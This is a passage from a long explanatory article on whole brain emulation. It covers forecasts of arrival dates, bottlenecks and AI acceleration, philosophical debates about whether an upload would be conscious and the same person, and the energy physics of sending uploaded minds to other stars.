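The 50% figure comes from a later model. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) combines several uncertainties by drawing a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculating the year in which everything needed for emulation is ready, and repeating this many times. The quantities include the computing an emulation needs, the money available, and progress in scanning and in understanding what a scan shows. The spread of the resulting years is the forecast. Emulation tended to arrive early in runs where a less detailed emulation was enough, while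 computing was more often the obstacle in late runs.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, quotes the results of Sandberg's paper as a 10% chance by 2040, 25% by 2047 and 75% by 2074, with a median of 2059. The paper's abstract refers to 2064 instead, which *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* also gives as Sandberg's median. The difference probably reflects a revision, since the paper has a version numbered 1.2.

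All of these percentages are conditional on emulation being possible. For someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that it is, a 50% chance by 2064 becomes a 30% chance overall. People who quote the date often leave out this condition.

Hanson's main objection is that computing costs in the model approach a floor by about 2040 and never fall below it. After that, a project that still cannot afford its computer has to wait for a bigger budget. If prices kept falling, some of the model's late arrival dates for emulation would be earlier.

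In *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) described four scenarios but gave no median estimate. They judged the most likely scenario to be one in which emulation succeeds and people use it fairly cooperatively. They considered tiny probes that collect data inside a living brain one of the two most uncertain factors. Most work since then has gone into slicing dead tissue instead.

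### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, including both a group of experts on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and a group of neuroscientists in general. Overall, 70.5% of respondents agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, but respondents disagreed on which specific features or scales matter.

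Respondents were less sure that anyone could use this structure. Their median estimate was about 40% both for the chance of extracting any long-term memory from a static snapshot of a brain and for the chance that a preserved brain could in theory yield a successful emulation. Engram experts and other neuroscientists did not differ significantly on whether memories could be extracted from structure alone.

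Their median dates for emulation were about 2045 for the roundworm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The human date is about 60 years later than the median in Sandberg's model.

The 40% figure assumes good preservation. McKenzie explains in *How likely is brain preservation to work?* that the survey first gave respondents published findings on aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, the prize-winning method for animal brains. Results in human brains have been much worse. Kendziorra and McKenzie, who co-wrote the survey, also have a stake in the subject. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, and McKenzie favours offering preservation now. Neuroscientists who find the idea absurd may have been less willing to answer, in which case the profession as a whole might give a lower probability and a later date. In the survey that German and colleagues cite, US physicians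 gave a median of 25.5% on a related question.

### What people who preserve brains expect

Practitioners of biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later, are the most committed forecasters. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked 46 of them for forecasts, and 22 replied. Most of the respondents did research, and 59% had worked in the field for ten years or more.

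Of the 21 who gave a standard answer on memory, 17 (81%) agreed that it consists mainly of connections and synaptic strengths, not much above the neuroscientists' 70.5%. As a group, they expected emulation to be the first method that could revive people preserved by today's techniques. They rated molecular nanotechnology, which would repair the preserved body with molecule-sized machines, as almost as feasible. They disagreed about whether an emulation would be the same person as the one preserved.

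The respondents were cautious about dates. One question was when a regulator in a large country would first approve a preservation procedure for medical use, based on a measurable sign such as traceable wiring. Eight did not know, five expected approval before 2060, five expected it between 2060 and 2100, two expected it in the following century, and two thought it would never happen.

Invitations went to speakers at a biostasis conference and to people known to the team that wrote an earlier biostasis roadmap. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that this group is probably more optimistic than scientists at large, so the result is better evidence of what supporters believe than of what will happen. There were also only 22 replies, so each person accounts for nearly five percentage points.

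### From small brains to human ones

The people who study emulation most closely expect faster progress. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of that year's survey of the field, estimates that brains with fewer than a million neurons could be emulated within the decade. Candidates include fruit flies, small fish, bees and mosquitoes. It gives a likely cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

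Schons, who led the project, estimates that a well-validated emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish could take three to eight years from 2026. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these figures optimistic and says costs could be ten times as high, a mouse emulation could take ten more years, and a human emulation 20 to 50 more, which extends the human range to the late 2090s. The human estimate is for a generic brain, not a copy of one person's.

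The forecast budget of tens of billions of dollars for the whole emulation also depends on prices falling, because Schons estimates that a first human connectome alone would cost $100 billion.

Small animals come first because researchers can record most of their neurons and check a model's predictions against the recordings. With data from several animals, a team could remove one ingredient at a time from the model, such as neuromodulators or glial cells, and see whether the predictions got worse. Zanichelli and colleagues want this work to establish which biological details an emulation needs before anyone pays to collect them from a mammal. At the same time, they would develop the cheaper mapping and better computers needed to emulate mammals.

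Emulating a mouse brain would be harder than the increase in size from a fly brain suggests, because it would depend on predicting what most cells do from their structure and molecules. Success in a fly would not show that such predictions work. Schons suggests a series of studies, each larger than the last and probably costing tens of millions of dollars, to find out how much data emulating a mammal requires. The US National Institutes of Health aims to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033, so a mouse emulation in the 2030s would have to come soon after the diagram.

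In May 2026 the Allen Institute wrote that human emulation is "likely a few decades away", and gave the same three to eight years for flies and zebrafish. The article reports on the 2025 survey, and the institute's Anton Arkhipov is one of the survey's five authors, so the article is not independent support. Two of the others have business interests in the field. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the project's website (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), discloses that Shiu holds shares in Eon Systems and that Schons owns the company that coordinated the project.

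| Forecast | Smallest brains | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | None | One to two decades before human | Before mid-century, if level 5 is enough |
| Sandberg, 2014 | None | None | Median 2059 or 2064, if possible at all |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 312 neuroscientists | Worm, about 2045 | About 2065 | About 2125 |
| Schons, 2026 | Fly or fish, 2029–2034 | 2030s | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
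| Allen Institute, 2026 | Fly and fish, 2029–2034 | None | "A few decades" |

The forecasts conflict even for the smallest brains. Schons expects a fly, with about 140,000 neurons, to be emulated by 2034 at the latest, while the median neuroscientist doesn't expect an emulation of a worm with 300 neurons until 2045. The worm is harder to record than its size suggests, because it twists its body as it crawls, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. By 2034 it should be clear which forecast was closer. If there is no validated emulation of a fly or fish by then, Schons's dates for mice and humans should move later too, since they depend on that step.

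Enthusiasts have a poor record of predicting when a human brain could be emulated, as Merkle's 1989 prediction and Markram's 2009 promise show. Schons's forecast at least includes error bars and a first step that can be checked, and it draws on conversations with more than 50 researchers.

### People and money

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The number is probably still below 5,000 if it includes people doing overlapping work in neuroscience, hardware and software.

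Money is also short. The LessWrong post puts spending on emulation itself in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. At $30 million a year, a $200 million project to emulate a small brain would use the field's entire budget for almost seven years, so Schons's estimate of three to eight years depends on new funding. The US BRAIN Initiative, a public program that funds the wider field and paid for much of the past decade's progress, saw its budget fall by about 40% in 2024, from $680 million to $402 million, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review.

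Zanichelli and colleagues argue that the work also needs different institutions. Academic laboratories are good at discoveries, but an emulation needs large teams to build and run the same pipeline for years. They recommend startups and focused research organisations, which are non-profit teams set up to produce a particular tool or dataset. E11 Bio, for example, is developing protein barcodes. A sudden large grant would not speed up progress proportionally, because people take years to learn the laboratory techniques.

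### What AI could speed up

The project's press page, MxSchons GmbH's *Press & Media*, identifies experimental data as the main bottleneck, ahead of hardware and algorithms. AI can analyse data far faster than people, but someone still has to collect it from tissue and living animals.

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing tissue | Better recipes, robots to handle samples | Weeks of soaking, setting and swelling |
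| Imaging | Microscope design and operation | Building the microscopes and running them |
| Tracing and proofreading | Nearly all of it | Running the software on the images |
| Learning how synapses change | Choosing experiments, simulating molecules | Growing neurons, which takes 1 to 3 months |
| Fitting the model | Nearly all of it | Recording and stimulating living animals |
| Testing | Designing tests, spotting errors | Scanning another brain after each failure |

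AI can speed up tracing, and PATHFINDER has already cut the estimated proofreading by a factor of up to 84. Imaging can go faster only with more machines. The LessWrong post estimates that scanning a human brain in one year with expansion microscopy would take about 16,000 microscopes, $1 billion to $2 billion of microscope parts, and 1,500 to 4,000 workers at the peak. Finishing in three months would take about four times as much of each. The chemistry would still take several weeks, however much equipment was used.

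Learning the rules by which synapses change may be even harder. The post proposes growing human neurons in dishes, stimulating them in known ways, and then destroying them to measure what changed. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements an emulation would need. Simulating the molecules instead would avoid the wait for cells to grow, and it is the step where better algorithms could help most. But with current methods, each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one.

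Schons doubts that AI's gains would multiply across a process with dozens of steps that each depend on the one before. If physical work takes up 40% of a 25-year programme, ten years would remain even if AI did everything else instantly. The LessWrong post gives a much more optimistic estimate because it assumes an AI that can do all the intellectual work and a budget large enough to run the physical work in parallel. It estimates 3 to 12 months to learn the rules, 2 to 4 months to test them in a mouse, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human. These stages mostly have to follow one another, for a total of 7 to 20 months.

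That estimate allows for only a few mistakes. The post says each failure in the mouse would delay the work by weeks or months, and suggests that one or two rounds of correction are likely. Ten rounds of two to four months each would add roughly two to three years to the total. The history of worm models suggests that ten rounds would not be surprising, although the biologists who built them had far fewer resources than the post describes.

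### Whether emulation could arrive before superintelligence

The LessWrong post examines whether emulation could help people get safely through the arrival of AI that matches and then surpasses them. It concludes that emulation would almost certainly come too late, because a human emulation is decades away without artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten.

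Other AGI forecasts are also mostly earlier than Schons's date for emulating a human brain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It reports that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put AGI in the 2030s, while some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years. The latest large survey of AI researchers it cites gives a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. That is close to Schons's date, but Schons's date is for the optimistic case, and the survey's median was 13 years earlier than it had been a year before.

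If AGI comes first, the dates in the table are much less useful, because they mostly assume that research continues at about its present pace. The post suggests that AGI could make a human emulation possible a year or more after it arrived. AGI in the 2030s could then lead to emulation in the same decade, about a century before the median neuroscientist expects it.

The post estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, at no more than about five times human speed. At the middle of that cost range, an hour of an emulated person's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, depending on its speed, compared with about $200 for a highly paid professional. AGI would presumably be cheaper than either, so there would be little commercial reason to build emulations. People who want to be uploaded have a different motive, which the post does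 not consider.

The post also estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring the first human emulation forward by only about nine days, mainly because AGI could quickly redo most of the earlier work. It presents this as a deliberately simplified calculation, which depends on rough guesses about how much of that work would remain useful.

The post drew little discussion, though one commenter agreed that emulation was a bad investment for anyone worried about AI. The philosopher Bradford Saad separately reached a similar view. He once thought that emulations might help make AI systems share human values, but now considers them very unlikely to arrive in time.

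The post says emulation could still matter if a worldwide halt to AI development lasted long enough for emulation to catch up. It gives a 10% chance that international politics would allow such a halt, even if emulations proved useful. Its calculation also assumes that emulation would take 12 months during the halt, which is realistic only if AGI already exists and researchers may use it. If the halt began before AGI, researchers would work at roughly today's pace, and the halt would have to last for decades.

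## Whether an emulation would be conscious and the same person

An emulation could pass every test described so far and still be no use to the person who hoped to live on in it. It might talk, remember and plan without feeling anything, or it might have a full inner life but be a new person who remembers the dead person's past. Showing that it has the same kind of experiences would not show that it is the same person, because a molecule-for-molecule twin would have them too and still be someone else.

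### What functionalism implies

Many philosophers follow Thomas Nagel in calling a being conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. David Chalmers states this idea precisely in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state and the system's outputs depend on the present states and inputs. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they have the same organisation and are in matching states. Chalmers's principle is that any functional isomorph of a conscious brain has the same kind of experiences, provided the match is fine enough to capture everything the brain is disposed to do.

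Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition of emulation, in which the model follows the same rule f as the brain, comes close to meeting this condition. If the principle is true, an accurate emulation would be conscious. The principle would not guarantee consciousness in a digital twin fitted to brain scans, because the twin reaches the person's outputs by different internal steps. It also would not guarantee consciousness in an emulation that left out a process that affects behaviour, such as the peptide signals missing from the worm models.

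### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers defends the principle by supposing it is false. He imagines a silicon copy of someone's brain that has the same organisation but no experiences. A surgeon turns the person into this copy by replacing their neurons one at a time, each with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, until none remain. The person's behaviour never changes. But they were conscious at the start and, by assumption, are not conscious at the end, so their experience must either vanish at a single step or fade over many.

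If consciousness vanishes suddenly as neurons are replaced with silicon one by one, then replacing a single neuron ends it, and Chalmers argues that no known fundamental law has a jump like that. If it fades gradually, someone halfway through the replacement sees the bright red shirts at a basketball game as tepid pink and hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble. This person still describes vivid red and deafening noise, and believes the description, because the organisation that produces their reports and judgements is intact. They are rational, attentive and healthy, but wrong about nearly everything they are experiencing. Chalmers finds both outcomes so unlikely that he concludes the silicon copy would be conscious.

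A second thought experiment supposes that the copy has different experiences, such as seeing blue where the person sees red. Somewhere in the series, a change of at most a tenth of the brain must then make a noticeable difference. Suppose a surgeon installs the silicon version of that tenth beside the living tissue, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple look blue, then red again, yet the person would notice nothing, since their organisation stays the same. Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers originally thought this argument the more powerful of the two but now prefers the first.

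The philosopher John Searle imagined a different outcome of the replacement, in which the patient goes blind as the chips go in and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's horror would have to correspond to something in the brain, but the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and Searle would not attribute the new feelings to the chips. Searle's version therefore requires beliefs that correspond to nothing in the brain's workings.

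The neuroscientist Anil Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the argument is circular. Anyone who thinks neurons are essential will expect experience to change as they disappear, and a person's experience can change without the person noticing. This seems fair for small changes, but it is harder to accept that someone paying close attention could lose most of their inner life without noticing.

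Mogensen avoids both of Chalmers's outcomes, in which experience either fades or vanishes at a particular step. Nobody can say which lost hair makes a man bald, and consciousness may have a similarly blurred boundary. Suppose that an experience is a pattern of activity spread across the whole brain, and that the pattern has to occur in neural tissue. Replacing neurons with silicon preserves the pattern, so the person never has a duller experience, but it becomes unclear whether the organ still counts as a brain. Halfway through, there is no fact about whether the person has the original vivid experience or none. Mogensen acknowledges that both assumptions are controversial. Many people will also find it hard to believe that there could be no fact about whether someone is in pain.

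A more practical objection is that the chips could not exist. Seth cites neurons that seem to fire partly to protect themselves from damaging by-products of their own metabolism, and nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes. A perfect substitute would have to detect nitric oxide at an enormous number of places. Chalmers's principle is unaffected, because it concerns only systems that do match the brain. The objection is also weaker against an emulation than against a chip, since software neurons do not have to exchange real molecules with living neighbours. But Chalmers's argument gets from a brain to a computer through stages that are part neuron and part chip, and those stages would be impossible without the chips.

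### Searle's room and the simulated storm

Searle's best-known argument, the Chinese room, is about programs in general. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room, follows written rules for matching symbols, and produces sensible answers in Chinese. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) summarises Searle's conclusion that a program manipulates symbols in the same way, without any understanding.

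Chalmers's answer extends the replacement series. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny clerk, then having the clerks take over one another's jobs until a single clerk keeps written records of the state of every part. The clerk doesn't understand the records, but he only moves the process along, as electricity does in a chip. Any experience would belong to the whole system. People who accept the earlier steps have little reason to reject this one, though some will find a conscious system of paper records so implausible that they decide an earlier step was wrong.

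Searle also pointed out that simulating a hurricane doesn't make the computer wet. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) responds that a simulated calculator really does add two and two. Chalmers similarly argues that a simulation isn't wet because wetness depends on the material, but a simulated computer is a computer because being one depends on organisation. The hurricane comparison therefore works only if consciousness, like wetness, depends on the material, which is the point in dispute.

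Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, set out what a simulation would need for the reply to apply to it. Because a person can label almost any physical process so that it appears to carry out a given computation, they require that the computer's states be real distinctions within the machine, which affect what it does next and respond to interference as the brain's states would. A giant table listing the right response to every input would fail, because it reproduces the brain's behaviour without its internal mechanisms, but an emulation might pass. They conclude that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation has to name the relevant structure that it lacks, and supporters of integrated information theory have proposed one.

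### Integrated information theory and digital computers

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a kind of causal power that a system has over itself. The present state of each part makes some past and future states of the system more likely than others. Φ (phi) measures how far the system acts as a single thing. It is the amount of this causal structure that disappears when the system is cut in two at its weakest link. Where systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. A network in which signals run only forwards has a Φ of zero, however cleverly it behaves, because no part affects anything that affects it in return.

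In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) apply this to a computer that simulates a brain down to the biophysics of its synapses. They argue that the simulated neurons have only simulated causal power, just as a simulated star does not bend space around the computer. The real parts are transistors, each connected to only a few others, so Tononi and Koch suspect that the machine breaks up into a great many tiny systems with very low Φ, whatever program it runs. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) later worked this out formally in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*. According to Kanai and Ma, they showed that, under the theory, a stored-program computer can perfectly reproduce another logical system's functions without having the same experience.

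The objection is to the computer's physical design, not to silicon. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) notes that, according to the theory, a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious. On this view, an upload would be unconscious on ordinary GPUs but might be conscious on hardware whose physical parts are wired like neurons. Today's neuromorphic chips may not be brain-like enough, because many of them share circuits among several simulated neurons.

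The theory also conflicts with Chalmers's claim that consciousness could not vanish suddenly. Tononi and Koch predict that if someone gradually weakened the 200 million fibres joining the brain's two halves, one mind would abruptly split into two. Someone who accepts this can also accept that consciousness could vanish abruptly while a surgeon moved neurons one by one onto a conventional computer.

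When researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and record the brain's electrical response, it is complex and widespread in people who are awake, and simple or local in people who are in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. This supports integrated information theory's link between integration and consciousness in living people, which a functionalist can also accept, but it doesn't test the theory's claim that a conventional computer running an emulation would not be conscious. Nobody can calculate Φ, the theory's measure of integration, exactly for anything as large as a brain. The theory also implies that a light sensor with one bit of memory is very slightly conscious. Tononi and Koch accept this, while critics take it as a reason to doubt the theory.

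### Whether consciousness depends on life

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. The argument starts from the idea that the brain's main job is to keep the body alive, which it does by predicting and regulating quantities such as heart rate and blood oxygen. Emotions and moods may be how this regulation feels from the inside. The regulation reaches down into each cell, which constantly rebuilds itself, and it happens in continuous physical time. An algorithm, by contrast, is defined only by the order of its steps, not by how long they take. Seth expects that a program simulating a living brain would not be conscious, just as a program simulating digestion digests nothing, unless consciousness is itself a computation.

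Seth sees a contradiction in the hopes of people who want to be uploaded. If a network of abstract neurons were enough for an emulation, it would make sense to think that the mind is a program. But the more biological detail an emulation needs, the more reason there is to think that something other than computation matters. This is a good point against overconfidence, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A brain emulation may need ion channels only to get the timing of spikes right, just as an emulation of an old calculator may need a copy of a faulty transistor to reproduce its wrong answers, and the emulated calculator still really calculates.

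Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument for the view and describes it as a minority one. Its most intuitive support is that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. But all those examples are animals with a common ancestry, so they share many properties that may have nothing to do with consciousness. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers the biological view indispensable to the debate, but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, also welcomes the biological approach but thinks that Seth's reliance on prediction is probably a mistake. Chalmers replies more generally that nobody understands how neurons produce experience either, so our not understanding how silicon could do it is no reason to favour neurons.

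| View | Emulation on ordinary computers | Emulation on chips physically wired like a brain | Imitation that matches only behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism, as Chalmers defends it | Conscious, if accurate enough | Conscious, if accurate enough | No guarantee |
| Integrated information theory | Not conscious as the person was | Conscious, if the causal structure is similar | Depends on the hardware |
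| Consciousness depends on life (Seth) | Very unlikely | Unlikely, but less so as hardware becomes more lifelike | Very unlikely |

### The teletransporter

Even a conscious emulation might not be the same person as the one who was scanned. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that puts a traveller to sleep on Earth, records the position of every atom, destroys the body, and sends the recording to Mars. A second machine there builds an exact replica from local matter. The person who wakes on Mars remembers stepping into the machine and feels that the trip went well. Parfit asked whether the traveller has gone to Mars or died on Earth.

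The question of whether a reconstructed mind would be the same person is much older than the idea of brain emulation. In 1775 the philosopher Thomas Reid asked Lord Kames in a letter whether an intelligent being made from the materials of Reid's brain hundreds of years later would be Reid, and what to say if two or three such beings were made.

Destructive scanning raises the same puzzle about identity as teletransportation, and adds doubts about consciousness because the copy has a different physical make-up. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014) presents the puzzle as an argument against survival. Suppose a scan leaves Dave unharmed and produces a digital copy, DigiDave. It seems natural to say that the man in the scanner is still Dave, with Dave's friends and possessions, and that DigiDave is someone else. If DigiDave isn't Dave when the body survives, it is hard to see how destroying the body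 could make him Dave.

Chalmers also gives an argument for survival. Surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits each month for 100 months. Dave seems to survive the first month, and no later month looks any different, so the fully silicon person at the end is Dave. The surgeons could also finish in hours, minutes or seconds, with instant replacement as the limit. It is hard to say why Dave should survive a replacement lasting ten seconds but not an instant one. The two arguments have opposite conclusions, so at least one has a false premise.

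Critics of the second argument usually attack its last step. If a shipyard replaces a ship's planks one by one, most people say it is the same ship, but a replica built from scratch in the next dock is a new one. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* argues that people, likewise, can survive gradual replacement but not scan-and-copy uploading. It appeals to immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its later ones within the thing itself. Each stage of the working brain produces the next during gradual replacement, whereas scan-and-copy uploading relies on a recording made outside the brain. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2015) argues that both methods preserve identity equally well.

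Others trace identity through an unbroken stream of consciousness. If a scan leaves the person awake and unharmed, that stream seems to stay with the original body. Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, describes this as a frequent reason for calling the upload a copy. Destructive scanning breaks the stream, because the brain may be preserved for decades before anyone runs the emulation. But people generally regard patients who wake from deep surgical cooling, which silences the brain, as the same people. So a break in the stream can't by itself end a person's identity, although these patients do get the same brain back.

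### Body, mind and branches

| What makes a later person the same | The scan destroys the original | The original survives the scan | Two copies run after a destructive scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same living brain or body | The person dies | The original is the person | The person is dead, and there are two new people |
| Psychological continuity, with no branching allowed | The upload is the person | Neither is the person | Neither is the person |
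| Being the closest continuer | The upload is the person | The original is the person | Neither, if they are equally close |
| Survival can branch | The person survives as the upload | The person survives as both | The person survives as both |

On the bodily view, the answer does not depend on how many copies there are, and the view fits the way people ordinarily keep track of one another. But most people care about their brains because of the memories and traits they hold. If a disease erased all of these but left the tissue alive, few would feel that they had survived.

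Psychological continuity is a chain of memories, intentions and character traits in which earlier ones cause later ones. If this continuity made an accurate upload of Dave the same person as Dave, a second upload would be Dave too. By ordinary logic the two uploads would then be the same person, but they plainly aren't once one is looking at the sea and the other at a wall. Defenders of the continuity view can add a rule that continuity preserves identity only when it doesn't branch. But if a man walks out of the scanner unharmed after being uploaded, the rule implies that he has ceased to exist, which is absurd.

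The closest-continuer view avoids that result by choosing whichever later person is most closely connected to the original. Dave is the man who walks out or, if nobody does, the upload. But this makes Dave's survival depend on events elsewhere. An upload running in Oslo would stop being Dave, or would never have been Dave, if a technician in Lima started a second copy from the same file.

In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34% leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity, 17% towards a biological view, and 12% towards the view that identity is a further fact beyond body and psychology. When asked whether a person survives teletransportation, 38% chose survival and 31% chose death. Those with a psychological view chose survival by 67% to 22%, and those with a biological view chose death by 70% to 12%. The survey did not ask about uploading,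 which fewer philosophers would probably expect a person to survive, because the copy isn't biological.

### Whether identity is what matters

Parfit used branching to argue that identity matters less than it seems. Suppose surgeons could move half of someone's brain into a new body, and that half could sustain the person's memories and character. If the other half died, most people who base identity on psychology would say that the patient had survived. Now suppose both halves are successfully moved into separate bodies. The patient can't be identical to both, since they are two people, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. So, strictly speaking, the patient no longer exists. But each half has just what it would have had if the other had failed, and a double success can hardly be as bad as death. Parfit concluded that people should care about psychological connection and continuity,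 which he called relation R, rather than identity. Relation R can hold between one person and several future people, and the connections within it come in degrees.

For uploading, this would make the table's disputes about who is who much less urgent. Someone scanned destructively would have relation R to the upload, and two uploads would be no worse than one. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker reaches a similar conclusion by separating a type from its tokens, as one separates a novel from its printed copies. Uploading destroys the token but saves the type, which Walker argues may be worth the loss.

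The strongest objection takes the point of view of the person left behind. In another of Parfit's cases, the machine leaves the traveller alive but damages their heart. The traveller talks by video to a healthy replica on Mars and learns that they will die within days. If relation R is what matters, this should be nearly as good as ordinary survival, but almost nobody would feel that way. The dying traveller expects fear and pain followed by nothing, and the replica's good health does not change that. When people ask whether they will survive, they seem to be asking whether they will have any more experiences, and it is hard to see how the answer could be "to some degree" or "twice". The objection also applies to the destructive scan, because the replica is the same in both cases, and destroying the traveller a few days earlier seems unlikely to make things better for them.

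Parfit answered that this expectation is mistaken. Some sleeping pills erase the memory of the hour before sleep. A person who has taken one and is still awake knows they won't remember the present moment tomorrow, but doesn't regard the end of that hour as a death. The dying traveller's relation to the replica is similar, with a few days lost instead of an hour. But the person who took the pill expects to wake up, and the traveller does not. Anyone who thinks that expectation corresponds to a real fact will reject the comparison.

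### Deciding whether to be scanned

Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but would hesitate before undergoing it. The size of the gamble depends mostly on what the person would give up. Their chance of surviving is roughly the chance that the emulation works, times the chance that a working emulation is conscious, times the chance that a conscious one is the same person. The 40% median from the 2025 survey of neuroscientists could serve as the first factor. If, for illustration, someone put each of the other two at 50%, the product would be 10%. To break even, a patient with a month to live would need the upload to last ten months of equal quality, and a healthy person expecting another 40 years would need 400 years. Someone who accepts Parfit's view would drop the third factor or replace it with a degree of continuity.

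Waiting will reduce the technical uncertainty but may do little to settle whether an emulation would be conscious or the same person. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends with partly replaced brains who behave normally, few will doubt that those friends are conscious. He is probably right about what people will believe, but normal behavior would be poor evidence of consciousness, because an accurate copy would behave normally whichever theory is true. An upload would also report that it was conscious and had survived even if neither were true. Experiments on living brains could provide better evidence if they supported one theory of consciousness over its rivals.

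Some instructions for running an upload make sense on several views. Using hardware physically wired like a brain would satisfy functionalists and might meet the requirements of integrated information theory, though it would not satisfy Seth. Running only one copy avoids the possibility that a second would end the person's survival, and it gives up little if a person can survive as several copies.

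Choosing a preservation method is harder, because the better-tested method probably rules out gradual replacement, which Chalmers considers the safest form of uploading. He suggests that a preserved brain might one day be reactivated and then uploaded gradually. Cooling a brain without fixing it keeps that possibility open, at least in theory. There is much better evidence that the wiring survives when the brain is first fixed with aldehydes, but a brain fixed this way could probably only be scanned and copied.

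## The mass and energy case for sending uploaded minds

The main argument for sending uploads to other stars is that they might weigh far less than people. The energy a spacecraft needs is proportional to its mass, and reaching another star within a lifetime would take an enormous amount of energy. How much energy an upload would save depends on how much computing a mind needs and how heavy the computer is.

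### Distance, speed and energy

Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the Sun, is 4.37 light-years away, or about 41 trillion kilometres. The physicist Frank Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, estimates that a probe using today's rockets would take 40,000 years to reach it. The futurist Giulio Prisco, in *Why we should send uploaded astronauts on interstellar missions*, quotes a figure close to 100,000 years from the starship design group Icarus Interstellar. These estimates imply cruising speeds of about 33 and 13 kilometres a second. At a tenth of the speed of light, or 30,000 kilometres a second, the trip would take about 44 years.

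A moving object has kinetic energy

E = ½mv²,

where m is its mass and v its speed. At a tenth of light speed, each kilogram has about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, as much as a one-gigawatt power station produces in five days. A 100-tonne payload has 4.5 × 10¹⁹ joules. The same power station would need 1,400 years to produce that, and it is about two-fifths of the electricity the world generates in a year. Doubling the speed would halve the travel time but quadruple the energy.

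These figures are minimums because they leave out engine losses, the mass of any fuel, and the energy needed to slow down at the destination. *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* calls energy the primary obstacle to interstellar travel.

### Why rockets make it worse

A rocket moves forward by throwing propellant backwards, and until the last of it has gone, the engine also has to accelerate what remains. Going faster therefore takes more propellant, plus extra propellant to move that propellant. In algebra,

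m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/u),

where m₀ is the mass at launch, m₁ is the mass left when the propellant runs out, Δv is the total change in speed, u is the speed of the exhaust, and e is about 2.718. Each time Δv grows by one exhaust speed, the launch mass multiplies by 2.7. Today's spacecraft are mostly fuel partly for this reason, as Yahalom (2023) notes in *Paving the Way for a Multiplanetary Future for Humanity*.

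A chemical rocket's exhaust leaves at about 4.5 kilometres a second, and a tenth of light speed is about 6,700 times that. To reach it, the rocket's ratio of fuelled to empty mass would need to be a number with about 2,900 digits. Shrinking the payload can't fix that, since even a single atom would need more propellant than the visible universe contains.

Suppose instead that a fusion engine expelled its exhaust at 10,000 kilometres a second. A tenth of light speed is three times that, so reaching it would take e³, or about 20, tonnes at launch for every tonne delivered. Stopping requires the same change in speed again, which raises the ratio to e⁶, or about 400. A 100-tonne payload would need a 40,000-tonne ship even if the engines and tanks weighed nothing, and the engine would have to release about 45 times the payload's kinetic energy at cruising speed. Project Daedalus, a British design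 from the 1970s for a fusion-powered probe, would have weighed 50,000 tonnes at launch, according to *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019). It would have carried 450 tonnes and flown past its target without stopping.

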